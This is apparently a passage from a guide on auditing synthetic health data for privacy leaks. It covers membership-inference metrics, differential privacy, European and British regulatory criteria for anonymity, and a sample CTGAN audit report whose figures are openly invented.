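If half the targets are members, calling every target a member gives an F1 of 0.667. An attack with an F1 of 0.75 then has an F_rel of 0.25, above the proposed threshold of 0.2, and one with an F1 of 0.70 has an F_rel of 0.10.

The value 0.2 comes from its use in earlier studies. The organisers meant it as a starting point that publishers could adjust for the sensitivity of the data, the potential harm, and whether patients had received notice or given consent. Some panellists objected that people would rely on the number without adjusting it, or that too little evidence supported it.

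Like the AUC, F_rel can miss a leak that affects only a few people. An attack that identifies ten of 1,000 members with certainty and flags nobody else has an F1 of only about 0.02, well below the score for naive guessing, so the table passes. A report should therefore also give the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

### Everyone or only the outliers

The panel advised publishers to score every record rather than a group selected in advance as vulnerable. Many attack studies select such a group. Ganev and De Cristofaro, for example, concentrated on outliers because these people may be most at risk and their records should be the hardest to reconstruct. Yao and colleagues attacked every training record and exposed many people who were not outliers, which supports the panel's advice.

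The report should give the highest scores as well as the average, and compare the highest scores with the highest that chance alone would produce. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, an attack no better than guessing would have produced a top AUC of about 0.56 among 1,000 people. Few hospitals have the resources to train shadow models for every patient, so a reasonable compromise is to run attacks that need little computation on everybody, then use shadow models on the people with the highest scores and on a few with unique values.

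The panel also wanted results for several synthetic tables from the same fitted generator, not only the one intended for release. Pilgram and colleagues suggest ten. Comparing the tables shows how much the results depend on the random draw of rows. Measuring how much they depend on chance during training requires refitting the generator.

### Whether to report ε

Two panellists were uncertain about the panel's advice not to rely on ε unless it is close to zero. They would have accepted "small" values, but researchers don't agree on what counts as small.

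Ganev and De Cristofaro put more trust in differential privacy because its limit on privacy loss also covers attacks not yet invented. They acknowledge that choosing ε remains an open problem and that the limit may overstate realistic risk. To get close to the limit, an attacker may need access to the model's internals and a training table with only two or three other records.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because ε describes what the training procedure guarantees and attack results describe what the auditor managed to extract. A hospital that uses differential privacy should report both. Researchers are also trying to make ε easier to interpret. In SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, Jean Louis Raisaro, one of Pilgram's co-authors, discusses work from 2025 that treats re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction within a single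 framework based on differential privacy.

### The European criteria

A 2014 opinion by European regulators set three tests for anonymity: singling out, linkability and inference. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, revise these tests. The EDPB adopted them as a draft in July 2026, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the consultation, so the final text may differ.

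The table's wording for linkage follows *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. The last column applies the criteria to distance scores.

| Criterion | A dataset meets it if | What distance scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to one person | Copies of whole rows, but not a unique value in an otherwise different row |
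| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere | Little, unless the auditor uses only the columns that the other dataset contains |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person | Whether rows are unusually close to training records in general, but not what an outsider can learn about one patient |

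A dataset that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. If a dataset fails any of them, it needs further analysis, because the failure may not let anyone identify a person in practice. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

An inference is "meaningful" only if it could affect the person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. To test whether it depends on the data, the EDPB suggests producing the output once with the person's records and once without them. If the inference works only with the records included, it relies on that person's data. The definition of memorisation uses the same comparison. The draft also agrees with Pilgram's panel about people outside the data. If a bank learns from a table of old loans that a new applicant is likely to default, that alone doesn't make the table personal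 data.

The draft is stricter about individuals than the panel's proposed threshold. A dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so an attack can succeed by identifying one person, provided the attacker has enough confidence in the result. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker infers many salaries but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack doesn't count. An attack that identifies a few members without false positives is therefore more relevant to the legal question than one with a slight advantage on everybody.

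Researchers and regulators classify attacks differently. Ganev and De Cristofaro use membership inference to test linkability, while acknowledging that it doesn't cover links to outside databases. The EDPB discusses membership under inference, giving the example of a dataset from which somebody can infer that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A report should describe what each attack revealed, since the legal category may not make this clear.

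The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Synthetic data* that whether a synthetic table is anonymous depends on whether somebody can infer the original personal information from it. The ICO suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy, and accepts weaker measures, such as adding less noise, when the data stays in a secure research environment. It also warns that some purposes, such as detecting fraud, need the outliers, so an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness may be impossible.

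The EDPB draft likewise allows data to be anonymous for one recipient but not another, so a report has to state who will receive the table. If the hospital also shares the fitted generator, the model needs a separate assessment. The French regulator, CNIL, provides a method for this in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*.

### A sample report

All the figures below are invented. They describe a hospital that wants to publish a table from CTGAN.

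| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Data split | 20,000 patients with one row each, divided at random into 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout records |
| Release | 10,000 synthetic rows with 15 columns, open to the public |
| Training runs | Five with different random seeds, plus one with planted records; the hospital chose the run for release before seeing any results |
| Distance | Gower's distance over all 15 columns, from each synthetic row to the nearest real record; ties count as half |
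| Chance level | 50% |
| Closer-to-training share | 50.6%, with a standard error of 0.6 points from shuffled labels |
| Variation in the share | Average of 50.5% over ten tables from the chosen run; 49.8% to 50.9% across the five runs |
| Rare values | Five countries of birth occur in one training record each; three appear in the release and all five appear somewhere in the ten tables |
| Best of ten attacks that need no shadow models | AUC of 0.508, about what the best of ten useless attacks would reach; 0.13% of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
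| Planted records | 40 invented patients, each with a unique country; a coin toss put 19 into training, and the countries of 13 of them appeared in the output, against none of the other 21 |
| Guessing diagnosis from age, sex and postcode | AUC of 0.71 for training patients and 0.70 for holdout patients |

The report has to define its distance because the same name can refer to different calculations. Trudslev and colleagues, for example, measure DCR from real records to synthetic ones after compressing the columns into fewer dimensions. In their version of NNDR, an exact copy scores 1 but a near copy scores close to 0. The hospital should publish these results once and not offer a service that scores new tables on request, because attackers could use it to identify members.

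The figures support this conclusion: "The audit found no sign of widespread copying of whole rows, but the release contains three values that each come from a single training patient." The first half needs a qualification because the upper end of the 95% interval for the share is about 51.8%. Even if the other rows are equally likely to be closer to either table, the comparison can't rule out about 360 copies among the 10,000 rows.

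The figures don't support the claim "The table is anonymous, because its rows are no closer to the training patients than to other patients." CTGAN can't generate a country that isn't in its training data, so a neighbour who knows the only local person born in one of the three countries could infer that this person was a patient in that data. The ten attacks didn't detect this risk because three people among 10,000 barely affect their results, but the planted records revealed it clearly.

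The EDPB draft advises against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in it remain identifiable, and asks publishers to keep records of their tests. The hospital should merge the rare countries into a larger group and refit CTGAN before publishing anything. It would then have to repeat the audit, because these results apply only to the old generator.
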